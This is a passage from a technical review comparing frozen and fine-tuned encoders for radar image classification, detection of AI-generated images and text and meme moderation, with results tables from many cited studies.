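| DINOv3 | 43.6 | 53.7 | 17.8 | 17.7 |

These results weakly support freezing. DINOv3 scored just 0.1 higher frozen than tuned, far less than the variation between training runs, and only DINOv2's lead clearly exceeds that variation. An ordinary image network pretrained on labelled photographs did better when tuned, scoring 20.6 compared with 17.6 frozen. All these scores are too low for a usable monitor. The input format alone could explain much of the failure, since many of the encoders received the two radar bands in two of their three colour channels, with zeros in the third.

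Tamazyan and colleagues tested whether linear probes on frozen embeddings could sort radar images into 17 types of land, where guessing gives 5.9% accuracy. Probes trained on optical images generally scored near that level. Probes trained on the same number of labelled radar images reached 35% when they used embeddings from CROMA, Panopticon or a third encoder built by the team. All three encoders had radar in their pretraining data, and their embeddings contained usable information about the land. With these encoders, the earlier probes failed because they had not been trained on radar, so a builder in this position should label some images from the new sensor before tuning the encoder.

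### A frozen radar encoder with a bridge to text

Captioned radar images are scarce, and software generates many of the captions. In *Preserving the Manifold* (October 2026), Underwood, McKechnie and Collins argued that training an encoder on so little noisy text destroys what it learned about radar. They kept two encoders frozen: CROMA, which learned from paired radar and optical images, and the text half of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match photographs with captions. To connect the encoders, they trained a small network, the bridge, on about 50,000 captioned radar images. It turns a radar embedding into a vector that should lie close to the text embedding of a matching caption. A user can then classify an image by comparing its vector with the text embeddings of the class names, without labelling any examples.

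On a test with eight types of land cover, the system's top prediction was correct for 66.3% of images. Training CROMA along with the bridge lowered this to 52.7%, and training the text encoder instead lowered it to 10.4%. SARCLIP, a competing model whose encoders were trained on about 430,000 captioned images, scored 56.0%.

To measure how much tuning had changed CROMA, the team rotated and rescaled the tuned encoder's vectors to fit the original ones as closely as possible, then calculated the remaining mismatch. It was 0.351, where 0 is a perfect fit. The bridge's output differed less from the original vectors, at 0.210. Tuning works by changing the vectors, so a mismatch alone does not show damage, but here the accuracy fell too.

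These results support freezing an encoder when the alternative is to retrain all of it on a small set of poor captions. They provide less evidence about tuning it on reliable labels for one harm. Underwood and colleagues did not test LoRA, which might have done less damage.

The 66.3% is less impressive than it looks, because each image can contain several types of land and naming any one of them counts as correct. On a dataset with one correct answer out of ten, the same bridge scored 31.7%. *SAREO-FM* (Do and Kim, 2026) trained a small classifier on frozen DINOv3 embeddings of radar images from a closely related dataset, and it reached 38.2% with one labelled image per class. The two tests differ, but a builder who can label even ten images should probably try a classifier like this first. The bridge is more useful when users want to search for new things by name.

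A bridge also cannot supply information that its encoder leaves out. When the team used an encoder pretrained on radar images of vehicles and other targets, accuracy on land cover fell to 13.8%. Even an encoder trained on the right sensor may capture little about the subject of the images.

### LoRA on an optical encoder

In *Cross-modal learning for SAR target recognition using optical vision foundation models* (September 2026), Hirsch, Hopgood and colleagues made the opposite case. They adapted a small DINOv3 trained on photographs to low-quality radar images of ten types of civilian vehicle. A linear head on the frozen encoder classified 26.9% of the images correctly, and LoRA raised this to 29.8%.

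They then used photographs to guide the tuning. A frozen DINOv3 embedded aerial photographs of each vehicle type, and the team averaged the vectors to get one prototype per type. During training, the radar encoder had to classify each image and also move its embedding z towards the prototype p of the correct type. The quantity to minimise was

0.4 × (classification loss) + 0.6 × (1 − cos(z, p)),

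where the cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. Accuracy rose to 33.3%. With artificial prototypes, evenly spread out and unrelated to any photograph, it was 29.3%, so the photographs themselves seem to have helped. The finished model needs only the radar image.

For a monitor, the results by vehicle type matter more than the average:

| Vehicle | Training images | Correct, frozen | Correct, LoRA with prototypes |
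|---|---|---|---|
| Sedan | 364,291 | 41.6% | 19.2% |
| Box truck | 2,896 | 25.8% | 61.5% |
| Motorcycle | 1,441 | 6.9% | 3.3% |
| Flatbed truck | 898 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Bus | 612 | 70.9% | 87.0% |
| Semi truck with trailer | 353 | 3.4% | 0.0% |

If used to detect flatbed trucks, this monitor would have missed every one, both before and after tuning. Scarce labels can't be the only reason, because buses had even fewer training images and had the best results of the six vehicle types. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that buses stand out because of their size and radar signature. The images of some other vehicles may contain too little detail.

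LoRA alone added only three points here, compared with 24 for the original DINOv2 in Inkawhich's tests. Image quality probably explains part of the difference. Hirsch and colleagues also trained their plain LoRA model at a learning rate 250 times lower than Inkawhich's, which may have limited how much the encoder adapted.

### Unlabelled images or labels

Continued pretraining shows an encoder how the sensor's images vary, while fine-tuning on labels teaches it which of those variations matter for one task.

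Inkawhich compared the two on the task with 40 vehicle types and matching conditions, varying the number of labelled images per type. This comparison is fair even to the encoder pretrained on benchmark images, because it had not seen this task's test set. Accuracies are in percent:

| Encoder and method | 10 labels per type | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen | 12.2 | 29.6 | 48.6 |
| DINOv2, LoRA | 14.8 | 61.5 | 91.8 |
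| Plus 110,000 radar images, frozen | 21.6 | 49.0 | 72.5 |
| Plus 110,000 radar images, LoRA | 22.1 | 60.5 | 90.1 |
| Plus 68,000 from the benchmark, frozen | 51.2 | 79.2 | 93.2 |
| Plus 68,000 from the benchmark, LoRA | 51.7 | 82.7 | 96.1 |

The frozen encoders used the two-layer head. With ten labels per type, LoRA added less than three points to any encoder, while continued pretraining on unlabelled images from the benchmark added about 30. With 500 labels per type, or 20,000 in all, LoRA brought the photograph encoder to 91.8%, close to the 93.2% of the frozen encoder with the most radar pretraining. A builder with few labels but many unlabelled images from the right sensor should therefore try continued pretraining first. With many labels, LoRA achieves nearly the same result without that extra stage.

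The benchmark's images are close to a best case because they show the same vehicle types under the same conditions as the test. The 110,000 radar images from other collections helped much less. Unlike this benchmark, a monitor for a rare harm may also have hardly any examples of the harm in its unlabelled data.

Some radar tasks need little radar pretraining. Do and Kim compared frozen encoders on radar images of land cover, with 40 labels per class. DINOv3 scored 64.4%, and SARMAE, an encoder pretrained on more than a million radar images, scored 64.7%. Their own encoder, trained on those radar images and matching optical ones, scored 69.2%. Fields, forests and towns may differ in coarse patterns that an optical encoder such as DINOv3 already captures, while telling two vehicles apart depends on small arrangements of bright spots. SARMAE's training also pushed its features towards DINOv3's,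 which could be one reason for their similar scores.

Continued pretraining also adds less when the encoder has already trained on data from the sensor. In *Deploying Geospatial Foundation Models in the Real World*, Butsko, Van Tricht and colleagues (2025) tested it for WorldCereal, a crop-mapping service funded by the European Space Agency. Their encoder, Presto, had already trained on data from the same radar and optical satellites, though the optical images were processed differently. An extra round of unlabelled training before fine-tuning changed the F1 score for crop types from 0.809 to 0.820 on a random split of the data, from 0.650 to 0.645 on countries left out of training, and from 0.686 to 0.674 on a later year. But they fine-tuned Presto on labels both with and without the extra round, and fine-tuning hid most of the benefit of radar pretraining in Inkawhich's tests, so the extra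 round might still have helped a frozen Presto.

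## Detecting AI-generated images: where frozen features win and what they miss

Frozen encoders pretrained on photographs did badly on radar images until they were trained further. But a frozen encoder with a linear head often beats detectors designed to spot AI-generated images, and fine-tuning can make detection worse.

Early detectors looked for flaws that particular generators (AI models that produce images) left in the pixels, such as checkerboard patterns, and often failed on images from other generators. In 2023, Ojha, Li and Lee instead trained a linear head on frozen CLIP embeddings. *Simplicity Prevails* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) recounts that this detector carried over to new generators significantly better than networks trained from scratch. It is now out of date. In the paper's tests on images from the web, it averaged 61.7%, where guessing gives 50%, and newer frozen encoders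 do far better.

### Training on one generator, testing on many

Zhou and colleagues trained linear heads on several frozen encoders, using real photographs and images from a single generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tested the heads on four collections from social media and online art communities. The scores average the accuracy on real images and the accuracy on generated ones, in percent:

| Detector | Chameleon | WildRF | SocialRF | CommunityAI |
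|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, frozen | 91.4 | 96.1 | 94.3 | 94.8 |
| Perception Encoder, frozen | 95.9 | 83.6 | 86.1 | 97.1 |
| DINOv2, frozen | 60.8 | 70.5 | 64.9 | 58.3 |
| DDA, the best specialised detector | 82.4 | 90.4 | 83.2 | 84.7 |
| NPR, a typical specialised detector | 52.3 | 61.2 | 56.5 | 53.7 |

Overall, frozen DINOv3 averaged 94.0%, DDA 85.0% and frozen DINOv2 63.6%. Most of the specialised detectors failed by missing generated images. On Chameleon, for example, NPR recognised 99.9% of the real images but only 4.6% of the generated ones.

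DINOv3 is also newer and larger than the encoders inside the specialised detectors, so the table does not isolate the effect of freezing. The team rebuilt three of those detectors on newer encoders. Perception Encoder raised the AIDE detector's score on Chameleon from 57.4% to 91.4%, but a plain linear head on the same encoder scored 95.9%. DDA got worse when DINOv3 replaced DINOv2. Most of the gain evidently came from the encoder, and the specialised parts added nothing, though their settings may have suited only the older encoders.

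DINOv3's lead over specialised detectors varies with the test. On AIGI-Holmes, which contains images from ten recent generators, DINOv3 scored 97.2% and AIDE 97.0%. On AIGI-Now, which includes images from GPT-4o and Google's Nano Banana, DINOv3 scored 86.4% and the best specialised detector 69.5%.

These accuracies come with many false alarms. Across the four web collections, the DINOv3 head flagged about 6% of real images. If one image in 100 on a platform is generated, about six of every seven alarms would be false. Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, tested a head on a smaller frozen DINOv3 at a stricter threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, the head caught 75.6% of Chameleon's generated images. On the same platform, false alarms would still outnumber correct ones.

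### Did pretraining include generated images?

Zhou and colleagues argue that newer encoders do well because their pretraining data included generated images. The number of pages from two large AI-art sites in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, grew rapidly from 2023. Exposure to generated images would explain why DINOv3 beats DINOv2 by 30 points, but model size could also contribute, since DINOv3's largest version has about six times as many weights.

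The team also compared two versions of DINOv3 with the same design. The one pretrained on web images caught 89.5% of Chameleon's generated images, and the one pretrained on satellite images caught 12.1%. They conclude that the ability to detect generated images is "entirely contingent on exposure to generative data". The experiment cannot support a claim this strong, because the satellite version had not trained on ordinary photographs either, and weak features for everyday scenes would explain the result just as well.

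Encoders trained with captions provide better evidence of exposure, because researchers can check which words lie closest to an image's embedding. For generated images, Perception Encoder's closest match was usually "AI generated", while the original CLIP, from 2021, matched them to phrases such as "modern design". But these matches are a poor guide to how well an encoder's features support detection. MetaCLIP, from 2023, also matched Chameleon's generated images to "AI generated", yet its linear head averaged only 65.4% on the web collections. SigLIP 2 matched the same images to "genuine" and averaged 82.2%.

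In an earlier paper, *Brought a Gun to a Knife Fight* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025), the team tested encoders on images that could not have been in their pretraining data. The generated images were Midjourney pictures posted after the encoders' training ended, and the real ones were the researchers' private photographs of a campus. Perception Encoder's accuracy dropped to 68.1%, while DINOv3 scored 94.5%. The team took the drop as a sign that Perception Encoder relied on exposure during pretraining, but it still caught 91.7% of the generated images. Its accuracy dropped because it flagged more than half of the private photographs as generated, which unfamiliar generators would not explain.

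*Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva, 2026) gives further evidence that exposure is not the whole explanation. The largest DINOv3 had an AUROC that rounded to 1.00 on both PixelDiT and Scale-RAE, two generators released months after it. Model size also mattered, with an average AUROC over ten generators of 0.896 for the base version of DINOv3 and 0.988 for the largest, although both were trained on the same web collection.

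Exposure to generated images during pretraining probably helps, perhaps by teaching an encoder something that old and new generators have in common. A clean test would be to pretrain two identical encoders, one with generated images and one without, but Zhou and colleagues say this would take too much computation.

### A trace in the coarse structure

Cozzolino and colleagues also studied what the detectors respond to. They used a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They ran this process partly backwards on 1,000 real photographs, adding calculated noise up to a chosen depth, and then used the model to remove it. Up to about half the full depth, the regenerated picture looked almost identical to the original. But the detector's average score rose above 0.5, its threshold for calling an image generated, well before any visible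 change. The detector therefore did not need mistakes in the content, such as a hand with six fingers.

They then mixed each photograph with its regenerated copy, taking the low frequencies (gradual changes across the picture) from one and the high frequencies (fine detail) from the other. The decision mostly followed the low frequencies. Giving a regenerated image just the lowest frequencies of the real photograph changed the decision from generated to real. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) also describes a low-frequency signal spread across the whole image.

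This helps explain why frozen detectors tolerate moderate compression and resizing, which mainly remove fine detail. The frequency test used only one version of Stable Diffusion, so other generators may leave different traces. It also included only photographs whose regenerated copies the detector had flagged.

### When the head is the weak part

A frozen encoder may score poorly because of the head trained on it. In *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Cai, Tan and colleagues (2026) kept Perception Encoder frozen and started the head's weights at the encoder's own text embeddings of "AI generated" and "a real photo", instead of the usual random values. They then trained the head on the Stable Diffusion 1.4 images as before, at a lower learning rate.

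Average accuracy on nine sets of web images rose from 84.8% to 92.9%. With another image-text encoder, MoEViE, it rose from 81.4% to 98.5%, above frozen DINOv3's 94.3%. Heads with random starting weights scored only 84.3% and 87.9% at the same lower learning rate, so the learning rate was not the main reason for the gains. Both encoders already had the necessary information, but an ordinary head trained on one generator had not learned to use it.

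The threshold was also a problem. In a version of the head that started from the "AI generated" embedding alone, raising the threshold increased Perception Encoder's accuracy on web images from 77.1% to 96.6% but lowered it on four curated benchmarks from 95.1% to 87.7%.

Better training images help a little. In *SSAFE*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) grouped 28 generators by the similarity of their embeddings and trained on images from eight representative ones, along with recent real photographs. With 10,000 training images, a linear head on Perception Encoder scored 89.4% on the AIGIBench benchmark, compared with 88.5% when trained on the benchmark's own 288,000 images. The best specialised detector scored 79.4%. The head trained on 10,000 images still missed about 20% of the generated images.

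### Copies, local edits and photographs of screens

Many generators work on a compressed version of an image. A component called an autoencoder learns to compress images and decode them back into pixels, and its decoder produces the final image. Passing a real photograph through the same autoencoder produces a copy that looks identical but carries faint traces of the decoder.

Zhou and colleagues tested such copies, along with real photographs in which AI had redrawn one region, and generated images that had been through heavy processing. The table gives the share that each detector flagged as generated:

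| Images | DINOv3, frozen | DDA |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs copied by one of three autoencoders | 0.4–7.9% | 68.2–99.7% |
| Real photographs with a local edit, three editing methods | 45.0–61.3% | 46.5–64.8% |
| Generated images, original files | 93.0% | 89.5% |
| Generated images re-photographed from a screen or print | 64.7% | 29.8% |
| Generated images sent through social media | 71.2% | 53.2% |

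DDA does well on the copies because it trained on such images. Whether DINOv3's result counts as a failure depends on the harm the detector is meant to catch. Zhou and colleagues call the frozen encoders blind to these traces, but Cozzolino and colleagues treat the same behaviour as robustness. In their test, copying real photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.4's autoencoder reduced the share the detector passed as real only slightly, from 97.9% to 95.5%. A newsroom checking whether an event took place would want the copies to pass, while an investigator looking for any sign of AI processing would want them flagged.

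Frozen features fail more clearly on local edits. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to pooling, because the untouched part of the image dominates the pooled vector. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a head on the patch vectors. A specialised detector called Effort flagged 77% to 80% of the edited photographs. It also flagged 61% of Chameleon's real images and 82% of WildRF's, so its higher score on edits may only mean that it flags most images.

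Some newer editing tools redraw the whole picture even when the user asks for a small change, as Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*. Traces of the edit may then cover the entire image, so a pooled embedding should be more likely to preserve them. But a detector's flag still does not show whether the user changed a face or corrected a shadow.

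DINOv3 missed more generated images after they were sent through social media, but it also flagged fewer real ones (2.0% instead of 4.9%), so part of the problem may be the threshold. The scores of both groups seem to have moved towards "real", and a lower threshold might recover some of the misses. Zhou and colleagues give no AUROC for this test. Re-photographing a screen may also destroy some of the trace before the picture reaches the encoder.

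### What LoRA did

In their introduction, Zhou and colleagues write that LoRA mainly helps a detector make better use of pretrained features. In their list of contributions, they write that it "actively degrades" those features. Their results support only the claim of damage. They applied LoRA with ranks 4 and 8, training on the Stable Diffusion 1.4 images. Accuracies are in percent:

| Encoder | Method | GenImage | Chameleon | AIGI-Holmes |
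|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP 2 | Frozen | 89.2 | 93.0 | 94.2 |
| | LoRA, rank 4 | 73.4 | 81.7 | 82.3 |
| | LoRA, rank 8 | 78.0 | 88.0 | 89.6 |
| Perception Encoder | Frozen | 93.8 | 95.9 | 97.8 |
| | LoRA, rank 4 | 81.0 | 71.9 | 87.9 |
| | LoRA, rank 8 | 76.1 | 63.5 | 89.1 |
| DINOv3 | Frozen | 96.4 | 91.4 | 97.2 |
| | LoRA, rank 4 | 95.4 | 80.3 | 97.7 |
| | LoRA, rank 8 | 92.8 | 71.8 | 94.5 |

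LoRA lowered accuracy in 17 of the 18 comparisons and raised it by half a point in the other. The team attributes the drops to the encoders overfitting to one generator and losing general knowledge, which resembles the feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues analysed.

Other teams got the opposite result with DINOv3, finding that adapting the encoder improved detection. Cozzolino and colleagues also trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, and LoRA raised their average AUROC from 0.988 to 0.995. The largest gain was on Adobe's Firefly, from 0.922 to 0.974. On their nine web sets, Cai and colleagues report 97.2% for an adapted DINOv3 called ARA, compared with 94.3% for the frozen encoder.

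Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that it matters when fine-tuning stops. They trained DINOv3 with LoRA for at most one pass through the data and tested it at regular intervals on Chameleon, whose images came from a different source than the training images. They kept the version with the best AUROC on Chameleon. It beat the frozen encoder, the version from the end of the pass, and the version chosen by its score on images from the training source. It averaged an AUROC of 0.974 on 14 generators absent from its training.

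The choice of measure may explain some of the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, which can fall even when the ranking of images stays good. The teams that found gains mostly report AUROC, which measures only ranking. Even so, a builder with images from only one generator cannot tell when to stop tuning and should probably leave the encoder frozen.

### Reading an earlier layer

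Most detectors use only the output of the encoder's last layer. In *Intermediate Representations Are Strong AI-Generated Image Detectors*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for a better layer without changing any weights. They blurred each image slightly and measured how far its summary vector moved at every layer of CLIP, expecting the vectors of generated images to move more. Layer 13 of 24 best separated real from generated images.

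Huang and colleagues' method reached an AUROC of 0.930 on GenImage, compared with 0.813 for RIGID, a similar method that uses the last layer of DINOv2. On a collection with images from 4,803 generators, the scores were 0.891 and 0.638. The choice of layer explains at most part of these gaps. RIGID adds random noise to images, while Huang and colleagues blur them, and their GenImage score fell to 0.674 when they used noise instead. When they replaced CLIP with DINOv2, their score was 0.820, barely above RIGID's.

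Pandey varied the layer while keeping everything else the same. An image that has already come out of an autoencoder changes little on a second pass, while a real photograph changes more. With R(v) as the autoencoder's copy of an image v, and φ as the encoder's summary vector at one layer, the score is

s = −log(1 − cos(φ(v), φ(R(v)))).

A high score suggests a generated image. On GenImage, DINOv3's AUROC was 0.78 at layer 16 but 0.52, close to chance, at the last layer. CLIP's AUROC also dropped, from 0.85 at layer 14 to 0.59 at the last layer.

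Pandey returned to the copied photographs that Zhou and colleagues' detectors had passed as real. Heads trained on generated images, using DINOv3's last layer, flagged 15% to 25% of 1,000 copies. A head trained on copies flagged 50% using the same layer and 98% using layers 8 to 18. All of these heads flagged only 4% to 5% of the original photographs. So the usual detectors miss these copies partly because their training data contains no copies, and partly because the last layers discard much of the trace left by copying.

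A failed probe on the final embedding is therefore weak evidence that an encoder needs fine-tuning, because an earlier layer may hold the signal. Getting that layer's vectors takes no extra computation when the encoder runs, since it already produces them on the way to the last layer. But a builder who stored only final embeddings has to run every image through the encoder again to get the earlier ones.

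The recovered trace is fragile. A mild blur, or one resize followed by compression, reduced detection by 19 to 27 points for Pandey's detectors. On Chameleon, at a 5% false-positive rate, the head on layers 8 to 18 caught 33.9% of the generated images, while a similar head on the last layer caught 61.2%. The trace is also specific to one exact decoder. Stable Diffusion XL has two nearly identical versions of its autoencoder, and the training-free score caught 100% of that generator's images using one version and 7% using the other.

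A head that compares each image with its copy works better alongside an ordinary detector. Pandey added its scores to those of SimLBR, a head trained on 162,000 generated images. Both heads use the same frozen DINOv3. At the same false-positive rate, detection rose from 85.3% to 91.5% on GenImage and from 84.0% to 87.1% on Chameleon.

### Shortcuts in the benchmarks

Pandey also found a serious flaw in Chameleon, which several of these teams used. All 14,863 of its real images are 500 pixels wide, but only one of its 11,170 generated images is. A rule that checks only the width catches 99.99% of the generated images with no false alarms.

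Frozen encoders seem to benefit little from this size cue, because software resizes or crops every picture to a fixed square before the encoder receives it. Pandey built a version of Chameleon in which the sizes match, and SimLBR's detection rate fell from 84.0% to 75.8%. Only 2.4 points of that loss came from removing the size cue, and the rest came from the extra resizing and compression needed to match the sizes. Zhou and colleagues' heads also received resized and cropped pictures, so their Chameleon scores are probably only slightly too high.

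GenImage, the source of their training data, has a different flaw. Its real images are JPEGs and its generated ones are PNGs, so a head can learn to detect compression. That can't explain much of the success on Chameleon, where most real and most generated images are JPEGs, but it makes high scores on GenImage less convincing.

The method of correcting for size can also change which detector wins. On Synthbuster, a set of images from nine generators, Pandey matched the real photographs to the size of the generated images, first by shrinking them and then, in a separate test, by cropping them. The head on layers 8 to 18 beat SimLBR by 4.4 points on the shrunken photographs but lost by 9.7 points on the cropped ones.

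## Content moderation built on text and image embeddings

Whether a picture came from a generator is a matter of fact, but whether a comment counts as hateful depends on the platform's rules, the writer's dialect and what the comment replies to. A moderation monitor whose classifier head learned rules other than the platform's can therefore fail even when its embeddings contain everything in the text.

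### A moderation tool for Singapore

Singaporeans often write online in Singlish, which mixes English with local slang and words from Chinese, Malay and Tamil. General moderation tools miss some of the abuse written in it. *LionGuard* (2024) describes the first moderation tool from Singapore's government technology agency, also called LionGuard. In one example, an abusive comment uses "CECA", the acronym of a trade agreement with India, as a slur. LionGuard flagged the comment, but OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective and Meta's Llama Guard missed it. However, LionGuard missed a comment calling Malaysian residents leeches, which two of the other three tools caught.

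*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor, which runs on a Singapore government platform. It sends each text to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which returns a vector of 3,072 numbers. A head with 850,000 weights then gives one overall score for "unsafe" and separate scores for hate, sexual content, self-harm, insults, violence and other misconduct. The encoder has to stay frozen because OpenAI supplies only the vectors. The head may need retraining whenever OpenAI changes the model.

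The head was trained on 26,207 texts, 78% of them comments from Singaporean forums. Three language models labelled the texts, and the team discarded any text on which they disagreed. The team had chosen these three models from six candidates because their labels agreed best with those of six human annotators. Retraining the head takes under two minutes on an ordinary processor.

### What the F1 scores say

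Tan and colleagues report F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (another name for the true-positive rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, and it depends heavily on how common the harm is in the test set. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful texts at a 1% false-positive rate has an F1 of 94 if half the texts are harmful. If one text in 10,000 is harmful, the same monitor has an F1 below 2. A monitor that flags everything scores 67 if half the texts are harmful and 100 if all of them are. LionGuard 2 scored 100 on SimpleSafetyTests, which contains only harmful prompts.

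Before settling on the design, the team ran a pilot on about 31,000 Singlish sentences:

| Model | What the team trained | F1, own test set | F1, RabakBench (Singlish) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI encoder | Head only | 82.9 | 85.8 | 60 seconds, ordinary processor |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion weights | LoRA | 82.1 | 89.8 | 16 hours, large GPU |
| Arctic-embed | Encoder and head | 74.1 | 67.3 | 3 hours, small GPU |

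The final system, trained on the 26,207 texts, scored 77.0 and 88.1. Tan and colleagues' claim that the frozen design matches the tuned Llama Guard is fair for their own test set, but the tuned model leads by four points on RabakBench, and they tried only one LoRA setting. The two models also differ in far more than whether their weights are frozen, so the pilot is better evidence about which system to build than about how much freezing hurts performance. For an agency that wants to retrain often as slang changes, giving up four points to save 16 GPU hours seems reasonable.

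### Changing only the encoder

The team also trained the same head on embeddings from six encoders. Their table of results has errors. Three of the five figures for Alibaba's Qwen3 encoder are identical to those for one of Cohere's, so one row probably contains a copying mistake. Qwen3's score on the team's own test set, 87.2, would also beat OpenAI's 77.0, although the text names OpenAI's encoder as the best. The Chinese and Malay columns are the other way round in a later table. These scores avoid the obvious problems:

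| Frozen encoder | F1, own test set | F1, RabakBench (Singlish) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 77.0 | 88.1 |
| Cohere multilingual v3 | 72.9 | 64.2 |
| Cohere v4 | 69.0 | 61.1 |
| BGE-M3 | 63.2 | 51.9 |
| Arctic-embed | 64.3 | 44.6 |

Fine-tuning Arctic-embed in the pilot apparently raised its Singlish score by about 23 points, though the training data differed. The fine-tuned model still scored well below OpenAI's frozen encoder. A builder who had tried only Arctic-embed might have concluded that frozen embeddings can't handle Singlish.

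Some of the gap may come from something other than the information in the vectors. The team scored every system at a threshold of 0.5, which may suit one encoder's head better than another's. They also used benchmark scores to choose the English datasets and their proportions. If they did this with OpenAI's encoder, the final mix favours it.

### Local labels matter more than the encoder

With the same architecture, a head trained only on Singaporean comments had an average F1 of 80.3, one trained only on public English datasets had 45.3, and one trained on both had 81.5. The encoder was frozen throughout, so the 35-point difference between the first two came from the training examples. The head that scored 45.3 needed local comments with local labels, though its score would look like a reason to fine-tune the encoder.

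LionGuard 2's lead over commercial services may partly reflect its training on the local categories. On RabakBench's Singlish texts, it scored 88.1, while the services from Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google, none of which had trained on those categories, scored between 62.5 and 69.6. Largely the same group built RabakBench and LionGuard 2, using the same six categories for both, and had to map each service's own categories onto them. Training on the local rules with LoRA in the pilot raised Llama Guard 3's score on these texts from 55.2 as released to 89.8. On a test set from OpenAI, LionGuard 2 scored 70.5, behind OpenAI's service at 77.1 and Llama Guard 3 at 82.2.

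A high overall score can also hide a weak category. LionGuard 2's F1 for violence on RabakBench was 40.0, compared with 57.7 for OpenAI's service. For 10% of the Singlish texts, the overall head flagged the text but no category head did. The team calls this mismatch conservative and says that no harmful text is missed, but it compared the heads only with each other, which would not have revealed harmful texts that they all missed.

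### The failure in Tamil

LionGuard 2 is much weaker in Tamil. It scored 66.6 on RabakBench's Tamil texts, while Google's service scored 73.4. Native speakers then wrote 108 harder Tamil cases, 72 of them harmful. LionGuard 2 classified 40.7% of the 108 cases correctly, less than the 66.7% it would have got by flagging every case. Its accuracy on similar cases was 85.5% in Chinese and 79.5% in Malay.

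The training data contained no Tamil except words mixed into Singlish. When the team added comments that a language model had translated into Malay and Tamil, the Tamil score on RabakBench fell to 23.1. They suspect the translations lost the toxicity or the context, which would have made their labels wrong. A head trained only on Singlish scored 50.9 on Tamil, so the small share of public English data in the final mix evidently helped with Tamil, although it barely raised the overall average.

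Tan and colleagues found that every encoder they tried did worse in Tamil, including one designed for Indian languages. This suggests a problem with the encoders, but none of the heads had been trained on genuine Tamil comments, which could also explain the result. Training the heads on a few hundred such comments, labelled by Tamil speakers, would be a better next step than fine-tuning the encoders.

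### Memes whose meaning depends on the pairing

The harm in a meme may come only from the combination of picture and caption. Guo, Zhang and Zeng (2026), in *GatedCLIP*, give the example of a picture of a skunk with a caption complimenting someone's smell. The Hateful Memes dataset, which Facebook released for a competition, includes sets of memes that share a caption or a picture but differ in meaning, so a caption that is hateful with one picture can be harmless with another.

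CLIP produces one vector for the picture and another for the text. Suppose a monitor averages them. Let the picture vector i and the caption vector t have length 1, and let a second meme have the same caption but a different picture, i′. If the picture and caption vectors are roughly at right angles, then

cosine between the two averages = (1 + i·i′) / 2.

When two memes share a caption and their photographs have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the memes have a combined similarity of 0.8. If the photographs are unrelated, the combined similarity is still 0.5, so the shared caption keeps the memes close together even when their meanings differ.

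A linear head can use small differences, so it may still separate memes whose embeddings are close. The greater problem is that a linear head on the average of the image and text embeddings gives each meme a picture score plus a caption score. If two pictures and two captions make two hateful memes when paired one way and two harmless ones when swapped, the hateful pair's scores have the same total as the harmless pair's. The head therefore cannot rank both hateful memes above both harmless ones. Multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate removes this restriction, much as the product of two coordinates did in the theory section.

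Guo and colleagues trained a linear head on averaged CLIP vectors and got an AUROC of 0.49. They reached 0.66 with small trained networks on each vector and a learned weighting between picture and text. Both versions kept CLIP frozen. The 0.49 probably understates what a linear head can do. They report that up to 40% of these memes don't require both the picture and the text, so a properly trained head should beat chance.

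### Training that pushes lookalikes apart

In *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning*, Mei, Chen and colleagues (2023) started from HateCLIPper, an earlier system that multiplies CLIP's image and text vectors and passes the result through trained layers. They found that its embeddings still placed hateful memes next to their harmless lookalikes.

Their method searches the training set for two neighbours of each meme: the most similar one with the same label, and the most similar one with the opposite label. The opposite-label neighbour is often a lookalike made by changing the picture or the caption. With s⁺ as the meme's cosine similarity to the same-label neighbour, and s⁻ as its similarity to each opposite-label meme in the comparison, training minimises

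−log [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + Σ exp(s⁻)) ]

together with the usual classification loss. The sum covers the closest opposite-label meme and others from the same training batch. After each pass through the data, the method embeds the training set again, so the neighbours change as the space does.

Training changes only about five million weights, all in layers above CLIP, and takes half an hour on one GPU. In three published examples, the cosine similarity between a hateful meme and its harmless lookalikes fell from 0.70 to 0.91 down to −0.57 to −1.00. Mei and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate corrected mistakes, so typical changes may be smaller. On 24 validation memes of this kind, correct answers rose from 16 to 20. Over the whole test set, AUROC rose only from 0.855 to 0.870.

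Since CLIP never changed, its vectors must already have contained the information needed to correct those four memes. They may lack the information needed to correct other errors. Mei and colleagues report that the system can't recognise subtle facial expressions, and they suggest using a stronger image encoder.

### What tuned multimodal models reach

Much of the same team later tuned larger models that process the picture and the caption together. Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection*, adapted Qwen2-VL, an open model with 7 billion weights, using LoRA. They then froze it again and trained a small network on top with the neighbour method. These are the AUROCs on Hateful Memes and on HarMeme, a set of memes about COVID-19:

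| System | Hateful Memes | HarMeme |
|---|---|---|
| HateCLIPper, CLIP frozen | 0.855 | 0.897 |
| The same, trained with neighbours | 0.870 | 0.918 |
| Qwen2-VL frozen, small network trained with neighbours | 0.844 | 0.901 |
| Qwen2-VL, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.863 | 0.918 |
| Qwen2-VL, LoRA, then neighbours | 0.911 | 0.932 |

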